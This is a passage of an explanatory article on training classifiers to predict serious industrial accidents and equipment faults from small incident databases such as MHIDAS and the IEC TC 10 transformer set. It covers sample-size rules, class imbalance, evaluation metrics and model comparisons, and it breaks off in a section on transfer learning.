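# Predicting serious industrial failures from small incident databases: sample size, class imbalance and evaluation

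## Incident databases and the classifiers trained on them

Serious industrial failures, such as a toxic cloud released from a chemical plant, overstressed rock bursting into a mine tunnel or an electric arc destroying a power transformer from the inside, are rare but have heavy consequences. Regulators, research bodies and companies record these events in incident databases, usually with one record per event. Because each record describes the circumstances and the outcome, engineers use the databases to train classifiers, computer models that assign a new case to a class such as "fatal" or "not fatal". A good classifier could help a safety manager decide which kinds of release need the most protection, or help a grid operator diagnose a transformer without opening it.

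The small number of cases makes serious failures hard to predict. A database with thousands of records may contain only a few dozen of the most serious incidents, and many engineering collections hold only one or two hundred cases in total. A model trained on so few examples can fit their incidental details and then fail on new cases, and a test on equally few examples may not reveal the failure.

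### How an incident becomes a record

The Major Hazard Incident Data Service (MHIDAS) is a typical large database of chemical accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Safety and Reliability Directorate launched it in 1986 to cover incidents with hazardous materials that affected, or could have affected, the public outside the site. Its compilers used press cuttings, magazines, journals and published reports, according to *Investigating Occupational and Operational Industrial Safety Data through Business Intelligence* by Nakhal Akel, Patriarca and colleagues. Updates stopped in the early 2000s. *Learning From Major Accidents* (Tamascelli, Paltrinieri and Cozzani, 2022) reports that the last version has 8,972 records and 22 attributes.

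Most attributes are codes from a fixed list. A MHIDAS record has fields for the date and place, the general cause (such as "mechanical failure" or "human error"), the specific cause (such as "brittle fracture"), the equipment where the incident began, the substance and its hazard class, the tons released, the ignition source and the type of incident. It also has fields for the nearby population density and the numbers of people evacuated, injured and killed. Nakhal Akel and colleagues explain that MHIDAS has a separate record for each substance involved, so a fire that consumed three chemicals can appear three times.

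Other databases depend on a legal duty to report. The European Union's Seveso III directive requires member states to investigate major accidents and report them to eMARS, the European Commission's accident database. The threshold is high enough that only about 10% of 330 major-hazard losses of containment in Dutch data for 2004 to 2018 qualified, according to slides from a workshop of the Joint Research Centre (2018), the Commission's science service. The French database ARIA is broader and includes any event that its operators consider dangerous to health, public safety or the environment. The difference shows in the number of hydrogen events, which *Analyzing Hydrogen-Related Undesired Events* (Campari, Stefana and colleagues, 2023) lists as 395 in ARIA, 104 in MHIDAS and 96 in eMARS.

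Engineering collections are smaller and their records more exact. The best-known collection for transformers is named after IEC TC 10, a technical committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Large transformers are immersed in oil, which overheating or electrical discharge breaks down into dissolved gases. Acetylene points to arcing, for example, and ethylene to oil breakdown at high temperature. Laboratories measure these gases in oil samples, a method called dissolved gas analysis. Each fault record in the IEC TC 10 set pairs such measurements with the fault that engineers identified by looking inside the failed transformer, as *A Review of Faults Detectable by Gas-in-Oil Analysis in Transformers* explains.

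That inspection keeps the set small. Dhini, Faqih and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven Fault Diagnosis of Power Transformers using Dissolved Gas Analysis (DGA)*, count 117 faults in it, nine of them partial discharges (small local discharges in the insulation). Gas measurements without a confirmed fault are much more plentiful. The trade publication Transformer Technology describes a collection of 1,391,436 usable gas reports from 313,076 transformers. Because confirmed diagnoses are scarce, researchers keep returning to the same cases. Le, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer fault diagnosis using an efficient simulation-driven variational quantum classifier*, still used the IEC TC 10 set, with 118 samples by their count, as external test data.

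Researchers who want more cases usually merge older collections. *Fault Diagnosis in Power Transformers Using Resampled Dissolved Gas Analysis* (Thavasilingam and Sivaraju, 2026) combines 592 transformer faults from five publications. *A datacentric long term rockburst intensity prediction for underground excavations* (Kayembe and Ferentinou, 2025) uses 254 cases from four earlier sources. A rockburst is the sudden, violent ejection of rock from the wall of a deep excavation. Merged collections can contain the same case twice, which matters when testing a model.

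In *Towards Safer Operations*, Inoue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had experts code 2,159 Japanese reports of high-pressure gas incidents from the chemical, petrochemical and oil-refining industries. The table compares these collections. Its rockburst counts are calculated from the percentages reported in the rockburst study.

| Collection | Cases | Cases per class |
|---|---|---|
| IEC TC 10 transformer faults | 117 | partial discharge 9; low-energy discharge 26; high-energy discharge 48; thermal fault below 700 °C 16; thermal fault above 700 °C 18 |
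| Transformer faults merged by Thavasilingam and Sivaraju | 592 | partial discharge 55; low-energy discharge 127; high-energy discharge 141; low, medium and high thermal faults 114, 65 and 90 |
| Rockbursts | 254 | none 52; weak 62; moderate 100; strong 40 |
| Japanese high-pressure gas incidents | 2,159 | leak only 1,510; fire or explosion only 337; leak with property damage 24; five other classes 288 in all |
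| MHIDAS | 8,972 | more than 1,000 killed 5; more than 1,000 injured 13 |

A larger database can contain fewer examples of the rare class. MHIDAS has about 35 times as many records as the rockburst collection, but only five of them involve more than 1,000 deaths, while the rockburst collection has 40 strong rockbursts.

### Occurrence, type and severity

"Predicting accidents" can mean three different tasks. Occurrence prediction estimates whether an incident will happen at a given plant in a given period. Type classification names the kind of incident or fault, once there is one. Severity prediction estimates how much harm an incident does, given that it has happened. If x stands for everything known about the plant and the situation, occurrence and severity combine as follows:

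P(severe incident | x) = P(incident | x) × P(severe | incident, x)

A database that contains only incidents can be used to estimate only the second factor on the right. Estimating the first also requires records of uneventful operation. Researchers mostly choose targets that incident data can support. In a review of machine learning on accident data, Tamascelli and colleagues found that most studies try to predict severity, identify the accident type or find influencing factors.

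The tasks get mixed up over the "influencing factors". In the hydrogen database that Campari and colleagues built, 202 of 325 events (62%) happened during normal operation and 14.5% during maintenance. Which state is more dangerous depends on how many hours plants spend in each. If they spend 95% of their time in normal operation and 2% in maintenance, the incident rate per hour of maintenance is (14.5/2) ÷ (62/95), or about 11 times the rate in normal operation. If they spend 77% in normal operation and 20% in maintenance, the rate in maintenance is slightly lower than in normal operation. The 325 records are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires exposure data, meaning a count of the hours, plants or workers at risk. The Dutch occupational risk project that the Joint Research Centre slides describe lists such data separately from its accident data.

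Severity models are limited by when their inputs become known. Tamascelli and colleagues used attributes that include the ignition source, the incident type and the number of people evacuated. None of these is known before the incident, and the number evacuated may not be known until it is over. Anyone who uses such a model for planning has to assume values for them, so the model predicts the severity of a hypothetical incident.

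Some collections also include cases without a failure, so classifiers trained on them can learn to detect faults as well as identify their type. The transformer data in *Handling Imbalanced Datasets Through Optimum-Path Forest* (2022) comprise 1,012 normal samples, 57 thermal faults and 74 electrical faults. Thavasilingam and Sivaraju added 145 healthy transformers to their 592 faults, and one in five rockburst cases is labelled "none". Faults make up 11% of the first transformer collection and 80% of the second, but neither figure is the failure rate of a power grid, because the proportions in all these collections reflect what the compilers could find.

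Dhini and colleagues combined the 117 IEC TC 10 faults with 50 normal samples from the same source and 99 from one power plant in Jakarta. No fault in their data came from Jakarta, so a classifier could separate many of the normal cases from the faults by traits peculiar to that plant's oil, without having learned much about faults.

### Features, labels and models

To train a classifier, researchers divide the columns of a database into features, which the model receives as input, and a label, which is the class it has to predict. In the rockburst collection, the label is the intensity grade. Four of the six features are independent measurements: the stress around the opening, the rock's compressive strength, its tensile strength, and an index of how much strain energy it can store. The other two are ratios calculated from these measurements, stress to compressive strength and compressive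 strength to tensile strength.

Coded attributes must be converted to numbers before a classifier can use them. A common method is to give each code its own column, with a 1 where the code applies and a 0 elsewhere. Numerical outcomes may need to be grouped. The MHIDAS work, for example, grouped the number of deaths into classes such as "none", "1–10" and "10–100".

The researchers then split the records into a training set and a test set. They adjust the model's internal numbers to fit the training set, then measure its performance on the test set, which they did not use for fitting. Many studies also set aside a validation set for choosing between versions of the model. Kayembe and Ferentinou give 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing as the typical division. With 254 rockbursts, this leaves 38 cases for testing, about six of them strong.

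The way records are split between training and test sets can determine the result. *Learning from major accidents* (Tamascelli, Solini and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of MHIDAS, used 7,100 records for training and 1,872 for testing. Of the 290 records that involve ammonia, 153 were in the test set, where a random split would have put about 60. The training set had 14 ammonia accidents with one to ten deaths, and the test set had 29. Two of the three models, including the one ranked best in the study, identified four of those 29.

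The models themselves range from simple to elaborate. A feature-based classifier works from a table of chosen attributes. Logistic regression, the plainest of them, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training finds the weights b that make the known labels most probable. A positive weight on "toxic", for example, raises the predicted odds of deaths by the same factor whatever the other features are. The model therefore misses the effects of combinations of features unless someone adds them as extra columns. A random forest handles combinations better. It builds many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

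A neural network puts layers of intermediate quantities, called hidden units, between the features and the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. Stacked layers can represent complicated interactions between features, but they need many more weights. The network in the ammonia study by Tamascelli, Paltrinieri and Cozzani has hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units. The connections between those layers alone have 1,024 × 512 + 512 × 256 = 655,360 weights, and the researchers had 8,972 records to set them.

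In both MHIDAS studies, a purely linear model scored higher overall than the deep network, despite the network's extra capacity, although a hybrid of the two scored highest in the earlier study. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because the overall score combines points for each severity class and gives the most weight to the gravest classes. The weight is up to five times for accidents with more than 1,000 casualties, and the whole database has only a few records of these. Still, the results give no reason to expect a larger network to do better on data of this kind.

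### The confusion matrix

Such a classifier outputs the probability that a case belongs to the rare class, and assigns the case to that class if the probability exceeds a decision threshold, usually 0.5 by default. The confusion matrix is a table of four counts that compares the assigned classes with the true ones.

The ammonia study provides a real one. The researchers trained their models on MHIDAS and tested them on 128 incidents from a separate database of ammonia plants and similar facilities. The rare class here is "one to ten deaths". At a threshold of 0.5 the neural network assigned no incident to it, since its highest probability for any of the 128 was 0.341. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 0.317, with this result:

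| | Predicted: 1–10 deaths | Predicted: other outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True: 1–10 deaths** | 8 (true positives, TP) | 6 (false negatives, FN) | 14 |
| **True: other outcome** | 20 (false positives, FP) | 94 (true negatives, TN) | 114 |
| **Total** | 28 | 100 | 128 |

Four basic scores follow from the table.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 102/128 = 0.80.
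- Recall is the share of true rare-class cases that it finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 8/14 = 0.57.
- Precision is the share of its rare-class predictions that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 8/28 = 0.29.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of the other cases that it wrongly assigns to the rare class: FP / (FP + TN) = 20/114 = 0.18.

The false-alarm rate is the model's 20 false alarms as a share of all incidents outside the rare class, while precision depends on their share of all alarms. The false-alarm rate was 18%, but 71% of the alarms were false because incidents outside the rare class outnumber those in it by about eight to one.

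Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.317 raised recall but reduced accuracy. At 0.5, the network missed all 14 fatal incidents but classified the other 114 correctly, for an accuracy of 0.89. At 0.317, it found eight of the 14, and accuracy fell to 0.80. The resulting recall of 0.57 is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the threshold by looking at results on the same 128 incidents.

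### Missing attributes and inconsistent codes

Some of those errors come from missing data. Five of the 20 false positives had no entry in 40 or 41 of their 47 feature columns, which left the network very little information to classify them with. Gaps are also common in MHIDAS, where more than 40% of the events have no information on the cause. Much of this is due to the sources, since newspapers report the date, the place and the number of dead, but seldom which flange failed or what ignited the gas. Internal records can also be incomplete. *Machine Learning at Work*, a study of a contracting company's accident reports, found many missing entries on causality and shallow descriptions of events.

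Most models cannot process an empty cell. Researchers can delete incomplete records, which is a problem when there are few records, or fill the gaps with estimates. Both MHIDAS studies instead used a placeholder code for "not available", which the model treated as one more value. This keeps every record and lets the model learn from the fact that an entry is missing, but it does not restore the missing information. In the earlier study, Tamascelli, Solini and colleagues checked how the errors of their hybrid model varied with the number of missing features, for the class of one to ten deaths. The model misclassified most records with four or more missing features and correctly classified most of those with none, one or three. Records with two missing features did not fit this pattern, which the researchers attributed to chance.

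Even complete records may not be comparable, because no common standard exists for coding incidents. Building the ammonia database meant translating records from more than nine sources, each with its own keywords and level of detail, into MHIDAS codes. Campari and colleagues began with 734 hydrogen records from two databases and kept 325 after removing duplicates and events in which hydrogen played only an incidental part. Someone has to make each of these decisions by reading the incident description, and another reader might decide differently.

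Inoue and colleagues measured how often that happens. Three specialists, each with at least six years' experience in managing high-pressure gas, coded the same 100 reports for attributes such as the cause and the result of the incident. The team summarised their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

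A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The specialists' agreement averaged 0.541, which the team calls moderate. When such codes serve as labels, the disagreement affects both the examples the model learns from and the answers researchers grade it against.

Incident databases sometimes have no field for the fact that determines the outcome. Tamascelli, Solini and colleagues compared two fatal crude-oil releases in their test set. Both came from pipelines after a mechanical failure, and their records were nearly identical except that one release caught fire. The model correctly placed the fire in the class of one to ten deaths but missed the release that did not ignite. That error was reasonable given the training data, in which only two of 112 similar releases without ignition had killed anyone, and both of those were acts of sabotage. How people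 died in the missed release is not clear from its record.

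## How many cases of each type training needs

A classifier learns about a rare class mainly from the cases that belong to it. In MHIDAS, any pattern a model finds for accidents with more than 1,000 deaths is based on five records. The size of the rare class therefore limits how many features researchers can use and how flexible the model can be. Most research on these limits comes from medical statistics, where the rare class is usually patients who die or fall ill, but the same calculations apply to accidents.

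### Overfitting

Overfitting means that a model fits coincidences in its training data and so does better on those cases than on new ones. Coincidences are common in small classes. Suppose a database has 47 yes-or-no attributes, each of which applies to half of all records and is unrelated to the number of deaths. The chance that any one of them has the same value in all five of the deadliest accidents is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. On average, about three of the 47 will therefore match in all five accidents by luck, and training on these records cannot separate them from real causes.

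With 20 accidents in the class, a perfect match by chance is very unlikely, but about two of the 47 attributes will split 15 to 5 or more unevenly by chance. With 200 accidents, a chance split of three to one or more is practically impossible.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression or the weights of a neural network. Each additional parameter makes it easier for the model to fit coincidences in the training data. A logistic regression with as many parameters as training cases can usually reproduce any set of labels, even random ones.

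The network trained on MHIDAS for the ammonia study has at least 655,360 weights, and the database has about 27 accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths. That is about 24,000 weights per such accident. This ratio overstates the risk of overfitting, because training starts from small random weights and usually stops before the network has fitted every record, but 27 accidents can still determine very little about so many weights.

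### Ten events per variable

The traditional rule of thumb for logistic regression is to collect at least ten events for each feature in the model. An event is a case with the outcome of interest, which here means a rare-class case. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, trace the rule to a 1996 study by Peduzzi and colleagues. Under this rule, a model with six features would need at least 60 rare-class cases. The 40 strong rockbursts in the rockburst collection would be enough for four features, but the nine partial discharges in the IEC TC 10 set would be too few for even one.

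Counting variables can be misleading when the attributes are codes. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* recommends dividing the number of cases in the smaller class by the number of estimated parameters instead. An attribute with ten possible codes counts as nine parameters, because every code except the baseline needs its own coefficient. A table with a dozen coded attributes, like the one in MHIDAS, can easily require a hundred parameters.

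The rule of 10 events per variable has weak support. van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) point out in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* that only one of three earlier simulation studies backed it. Their simulations showed that the errors also depend on other factors, including the total number of cases. Shamsutdinova and colleagues report that other researchers have recommended from five to 20 events per variable, with five being enough when the features are weakly correlated and the training method limits the size of the coefficients.

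A more basic objection is that the rule ignores how informative the features are. If one gas measurement separates arcing from every other transformer fault almost perfectly, a few examples are enough to show it. Learning from a dozen weak predictors takes many more examples, even if the number of events per variable is the same.

### The criteria of Riley and colleagues

In 2019 the statistician Richard Riley and colleagues replaced the fixed ratio with criteria that account for the strength of the features. The main criterion limits overfitting through a shrinkage factor, S. When a model is overfitted, its high risk predictions tend to be too high and its low ones too low. Multiplying the model's coefficients by S, a number below 1, corrects this on average. A target of S = 0.9 allows overfitting to inflate the coefficients by about a tenth.

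The required sample size follows from a short argument. The statistic χ² measures how much better a model fits the training data than a model that gives every case the base rate. A parameter with no real connection to the outcome still raises χ² by about 1 on average. With p parameters, chance therefore accounts for a share p/χ² of the apparent fit, which gives

S ≈ 1 − p/χ²

The Cox-Snell R² expresses the fit independently of the number of cases n, through χ² = −n ln(1 − R²). Overfitting inflates this R² in the training data to roughly R²/S, where R² is the value to expect in new data. Substituting that and solving for n gives

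n = p / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)]

For six parameters, a target shrinkage of 0.9 and an R² of 0.1,

n = 6 / [(−0.1) × ln(1 − 0.1/0.9)] = 6 / 0.01178 ≈ 510

At a base rate of 10%, these 510 cases include 51 of the rare class, or 8.5 per parameter. A Cox-Snell R² of 0.1 is less weak than it looks, because the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is below 1, and is about 0.48 at a 10% base rate.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on R², which researchers have to guess before they have a model. Halving R² to 0.05 raises the requirement to 1,050 cases, and doubling it to 0.2 lowers it to 239. When there is no earlier model, a cautious choice is 15% of the maximum R², as in some simulations in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*. In the example, that means an R² of 0.072 and 723 cases.

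Riley and colleagues add two criteria to the shrinkage criterion and use the largest of the three sample sizes. The first added criterion limits the gap between the model's fit in the training data and in new data. The second requires enough cases to estimate the base rate precisely, usually to within five percentage points. In the six-parameter example, these two require 236 and 139 cases, fewer than the shrinkage criterion, which therefore sets the sample size.

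*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* describes a model with 19 parameters, a base rate of 18.5% and a high R² of 0.356. The shrinkage criterion requires 378 cases, the fit criterion 488 and the base-rate criterion 232. The fit criterion therefore sets the minimum sample size in this example, and those 488 cases contain 91 events, or 4.8 per parameter. With ten weaker parameters and a base rate of 20%, the simulations based on 15% of the maximum R² required 898 cases, or 18 events per parameter, so no fixed ratio of events to parameters would give the right sample size for both models.

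Engineers who already have a database can solve the formula for the number of parameters their data can support. With an R² of 0.1, the 254 rockbursts support about three parameters for separating strong rockbursts from the rest, and the 117 IEC TC 10 faults support one. With an R² of 0.3, the numbers rise to ten and four. Six features are therefore too many for the rockburst data at an R² of 0.1 but acceptable at 0.3.

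For more than two classes, researchers can apply the formula to each class against all the others. *Discriminating the subtype of hepatic glycogen storage disease by routine blood biochemistry* did this for a decision tree that assigns patients to three disease types using three blood measurements. The formula required 243 to 381 training patients, depending on the type, but the study had 107, with 21 in the smallest class. The same shortage of cases is a problem for a classifier of five or six transformer faults, which has more classes to separate.

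A data set can meet the criteria and still produce a bad model, because the criteria set a target for the average over many possible data sets. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) measured how much results vary around that average in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*. They assumed a true model for complications of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, and used it to simulate a population of 100,000 patients. They drew 1,000 equally sized training sets, trained a model on each and tested it on the whole population. The procedure works with any kind of model, including random forests and neural networks, which the 2019 formula does not cover.

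For a logistic regression with ten parameters, the formula recommended 456 cases. The average shrinkage needed at that size was 0.89, almost exactly the target, but it ranged from 0.69 to 1.14 across individual training sets, and only 36% of the models fell between 0.9 and 1.1. This spread matters as much as the average because an engineer has only one database. With a version of logistic regression that restrains the coefficients, the researchers needed about 1,000 cases for a 90% chance of a shrinkage value between 0.85 and 1.15.

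### How much more data flexible models need

Random forests, neural networks and other flexible models usually need more data than logistic regression. In an early attempt to measure how much more, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014, *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*) simulated outcomes for three groups of patients and trained five kinds of model on samples of increasing size. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen event a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. They counted a sample as large enough when the AUC in the training data exceeded the AUC in new data by less than 0.01.

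Logistic regression generally reached that point at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Neural networks, random forests and support vector machines (which separate two classes by the widest possible gap) often had not reached it at 200. With six features, 200 events per variable would mean 1,200 rare-class cases, far more than any of the incident collections contains.

The test put random forests at a disadvantage because they can fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict well. On new data, they did about as well as logistic regression. The researchers also ran the models mostly on default settings, and careful tuning might have reduced the gap.

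Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, tuned their models and judged them by the average error in the predicted probabilities. They knew the true probabilities because they had simulated the outcomes, using the records of 217,216 heart patients with a death rate of 6.3%. For an average error of two percentage points, a formula designed for logistic regression gave a sample size of 1,182 patients.

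Logistic regression met the target at that size. Boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, needed two to three times as many patients, even when a boosted model had generated the outcomes. Random forests never came close to the target. When a logistic regression had generated the outcomes, the forests' error was 3.6 points with 1,182 patients and still 3.3 points with 15,105. One cause is that these forests calculate a probability as the share of trees that predict the event. When the event is rare, often no tree predicts it, so the predicted probability is zero.

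Boosting did better on a second data set, of heart-failure patients, where it met targets of three and two points at the recommended sample sizes. The regression needed 44 parameters to represent curved relationships in that data set. How much extra data a flexible model needs therefore depends on how complicated the simpler alternative has to be.

Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared the sample sizes that different calculation methods give for three medical examples. For logistic regression with ten features and a base rate of 6.3%, the sizes ranged from 200 to 6,000 cases. Flexible models needed five to ten times as many on average, with estimates from 2,000 to tens of thousands. Even two programs with the same target for the same regression gave 940 and 3,510 cases, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

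In *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained forests and boosted trees on samples from 13 large health data sets. They concluded that the formula of Riley and colleagues greatly overestimates how many cases these models need. For one set of COVID-19 records, the formula gave 19,168 cases, but boosted trees reached the researchers' target with 670. About 1.5% of those records had the outcome, so the 670 cases would include about ten events.

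The disagreement comes mainly from the target. Mitsakakis and colleagues asked for 85% of the AUC that the same model reaches with all the data. This is a modest goal, since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the full data give 0.80, the target is 0.68, which retains only 60% of the model's advantage over guessing. If the full data give less than 0.59, guessing meets the target. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, which the shrinkage criterion is meant to protect. The smaller sample may be enough for a safety manager who needs a rough ranking of release scenarios, but not for one who compares the predicted probability of deaths with a fixed limit.

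### Faulty and healthy examples

Some equipment data include many healthy examples and very few faults. More healthy examples are usually easy to get, but they improve a classifier much less than more faults do. A simple comparison of averages shows why. If a measurement has variance σ² in both classes, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is

standard error = σ √(1/n_faulty + 1/n_healthy)

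With 20 faulty and 1,000 healthy examples, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.001. Collecting 9,000 more healthy examples reduces the standard error by less than 1%, while collecting 20 more faulty ones reduces it by 29%.

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) found the same pattern with more complicated models. It compared 14 anomaly detectors, which are programs that score how likely an item is to be faulty. The training sets had 1,000 to 10,000 simulated examples, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty, and the test set had 40,000. The healthy examples formed three clusters, and the faulty ones were scattered over the surface of a sphere, or its equivalent in ten dimensions.

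The number of faulty examples largely determined which detector was best, and in most cases adding healthy examples made no significant difference. With fewer than 20 faults, the best detectors ignored the labels and flagged examples far from their neighbours. At around 30 to 50 faults, detectors that learn from the labels improved sharply. These included support vector machines, boosted trees, and a hybrid that feeds the scores of label-free detectors into boosted trees. The hybrid had an advantage with ten features but not with two.

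The fault rate alone is therefore a poor guide to which method to use. At a 1% rate, a set of 1,000 examples has ten faults, few enough that ignoring the labels works better, while a set of 10,000 has 100, enough for the labels to help. Among the transformer collections, ignoring the labels would work better for the nine partial discharges in the IEC TC 10 set, while using them would help with the 57 thermal and 74 electrical faults in the optimum-path forest study.

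The exact numbers depend on the simulation. Wheat and colleagues approximated the sphere with about 200 small clusters of faults, so 20 examples left at least 180 clusters unseen. A real fault that leaves the same signature every time would take fewer examples to learn. The label-free approach also requires records of healthy equipment, and MHIDAS has no records of uneventful operation.

### The 2022 MHIDAS study

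In 2022, Tamascelli and colleagues studied MHIDAS, a large database with very few cases in its rarest class. They used 14 attributes to predict how many people an incident harmed, in five classes: none, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and more than 1,000. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, once for deaths and once for injuries.

They compared a linear model, a deep neural network and Wide&Deep, a combination of the two that other researchers had developed for recommending products. In Wide&Deep, the network receives all the features, while the linear part receives a few crossed features, which are columns that stand for combinations of attributes, such as a particular substance in a particular type of equipment. Training adjusts both parts together. The linear part is meant to memorise specific combinations, and the network to generalise to new ones.

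The researchers trained each model for 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 steps and reported the length that scored best on the evaluation records. This tends to make the results look better than they would on new accidents. Their main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all decision thresholds. It fell as the classes became rarer.

The 7,100 training records included about 20 accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths, and the 1,872 evaluation records included seven. The deep network and the combined model each found two of the seven, a recall of 0.28, which was higher than their recall for the more common class of 10 to 100 deaths. Tamascelli and colleagues suggest that the networks may have captured the right combinations of features, or that the class benefited from having more training cases for each evaluation case. Luck is at least as good an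 explanation, because finding one more or one fewer accident would have changed the recall to 0.43 or 0.14.

The models did better on accidents with one to ten deaths, which are much more common. At the default threshold of 0.5, the deep network found only 3% of them, but at a threshold of 0.011 it found 91%, with a precision of 0.29. The network ranked these accidents reasonably well, although the probabilities it gave them rarely reached 0.5. As in the ammonia study, the researchers used the same records to choose the lower threshold and to evaluate it, which makes the result look better than it is.

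In the weighted ranking described earlier, which covers all classes and training lengths, the combined model received 299 points, the linear model 242 and the deep network 179. Most of the linear model's lead over the deep network came from injuries, where it scored 134 to 80, compared with 108 to 99 for deaths. A third of all the points depended on the handful of accidents with more than 1,000 deaths or injuries, so the ranking is weak evidence that the linear model was better than the deep network.

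How the records were split also affects how to read these results. The paper gives the intended proportions, 80% for training and 20% for evaluation, but not how the researchers selected the records. Chance cannot plausibly explain the number of ammonia or crude oil records in the evaluation set. It has 153 ammonia records, more than 13 standard deviations above the 60 or so expected from a random split. It has only 99 of the 738 crude oil records, where a random split would have put 154, give or take 11.

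A split by date or order of entry could explain both. MHIDAS at first covered only incidents in which flammable substances ignited, and its compilers added toxic releases later. If the evaluation set consisted of the latest fifth of the records, it would contain more incidents involving ammonia, which is toxic, and fewer involving crude oil, which is flammable. The paper does not confirm this. If so, the test was closer to real use than a random split, since a working model must predict future accidents from past ones. But it would then be hard to tell how much the shortage of rare cases contributed to the poor results and how much the change in the kinds of accident recorded did.

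One way to get more cases per class is to predict a simpler outcome. Chebila's 2021 study, *Predicting the consequences of accidents involving dangerous substances using machine learning*, used the European eMARS database. As Tamascelli and colleagues describe it, the models for human harm predicted only whether an accident injured or killed at least one person. Separate models predicted damage to the environment and to property. Of the six kinds of model in the study, random forests performed best. Neural networks also gave good results but performed less well when class sizes were unequal.

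Grouping all accidents with casualties into one class gives a model far more examples to learn from than a class limited to accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths. However, the predictions are less useful because they don't distinguish a single injury from a disaster. The two studies' scores are not comparable because the studies used different databases and predicted different outcomes.

### Neural networks and simpler models on small tables

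A plain neural network did not perform best in either of the two accident studies. Mitsakakis and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons in which tree ensembles (random forests and boosted trees) beat deep learning on tabular data. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the differences between classifiers were much larger than the gains from resampling the training data, a common remedy for small classes.

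For small tables, the main alternative to tree ensembles is regularised regression. It adds a penalty for large coefficients to the quantity that training minimises:

−ln(likelihood) + λ Σ bⱼ² (ridge)

−ln(likelihood) + λ Σ |bⱼ| (lasso)

A larger λ keeps the coefficients closer to zero. Lasso can set some to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. Researchers usually choose λ by testing several values on parts of the training data.

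Riley and colleagues compared these methods at two sample sizes in a pre-eclampsia simulation. The smaller training set had 75 cases, about 24 of them in the minority class, which is similar to many incident databases. The true model had an AUC of 0.76.

| Model | AUC, 75 cases | AUC, 456 cases | Average error in probability, 75 cases | Average error in probability, 456 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
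| Logistic regression without penalty | 0.68 | 0.75 | 15 points | 5 points |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 0.74 | 11 points | 5 points |
| Lasso regression | 0.65 | 0.74 | 13 points | 5 points |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.68 | 0.72 | 12 points | 9 points |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.66 | 0.69 | 14 points | 11 points |
| Boosting, deep trees | 0.64 | 0.67 | 24 points | 22 points |

With 75 cases, ridge regression and the shallow forest had smaller errors than the unpenalised regression, and the most flexible model had by far the largest. But a penalty could not make up for the lack of data, because 75 cases are also too few to choose the penalty's strength (λ) reliably. The shrinkage that the ridge models still needed ranged from 0.34 to 7.15, so some predictions were much too extreme and others much too close to the average.

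The comparison favours regression because Riley and colleagues generated the outcomes with a logistic model and used fixed settings for the trees. They did not include a neural network.

Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues ran a test that was less favourable to regression. They simulated deaths among the heart patients using a 320-parameter model with many interactions between features, then fitted a logistic regression without any interactions. With 1,182 patients, about 74 of whom died, the regression still had a smaller average error than boosting, 2.8 points against 3.1. The two were equal at 4,225 patients, or about 270 deaths. Boosting had the smaller error at 15,105 patients, 2.2 points against 2.4. The random forests had larger errors than the regression at every size.

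For a rare class of a few dozen cases, the best-supported starting point is a penalised regression with a handful of well-chosen features. A forest of shallow trees is a reasonable alternative. There is little evidence for using a neural network trained from scratch at that size, though this does not apply to networks pretrained on many other tables.

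## Adding information from larger databases, text reports and pretrained models

With only a few dozen cases in the rare class, researchers can reliably estimate only a few parameters, so they also draw on larger accident databases, other companies' records, uncoded written reports, and models trained on unrelated data. Such information helps only to the extent that it resembles the cases an engineer wants to predict.

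### Transfer learning

Transfer learning means training a model on one task and reusing what it has learned on a related task, usually one with less data. The first data set is the source and the second is the target. For a logistic regression, the procedure has three steps:

1. Code both databases with the same attributes and the same codes, so that each feature has the same meaning in both.
2. Train the model on the source database. This gives a source weight sⱼ for each feature.
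3. Adjust the weights to the target cases without letting them move far from the source weights.

The third step can use a version of the ridge penalty described in the previous section. Training minimises

−ln(likelihood of the target cases) + λ Σ (bⱼ − sⱼ)²

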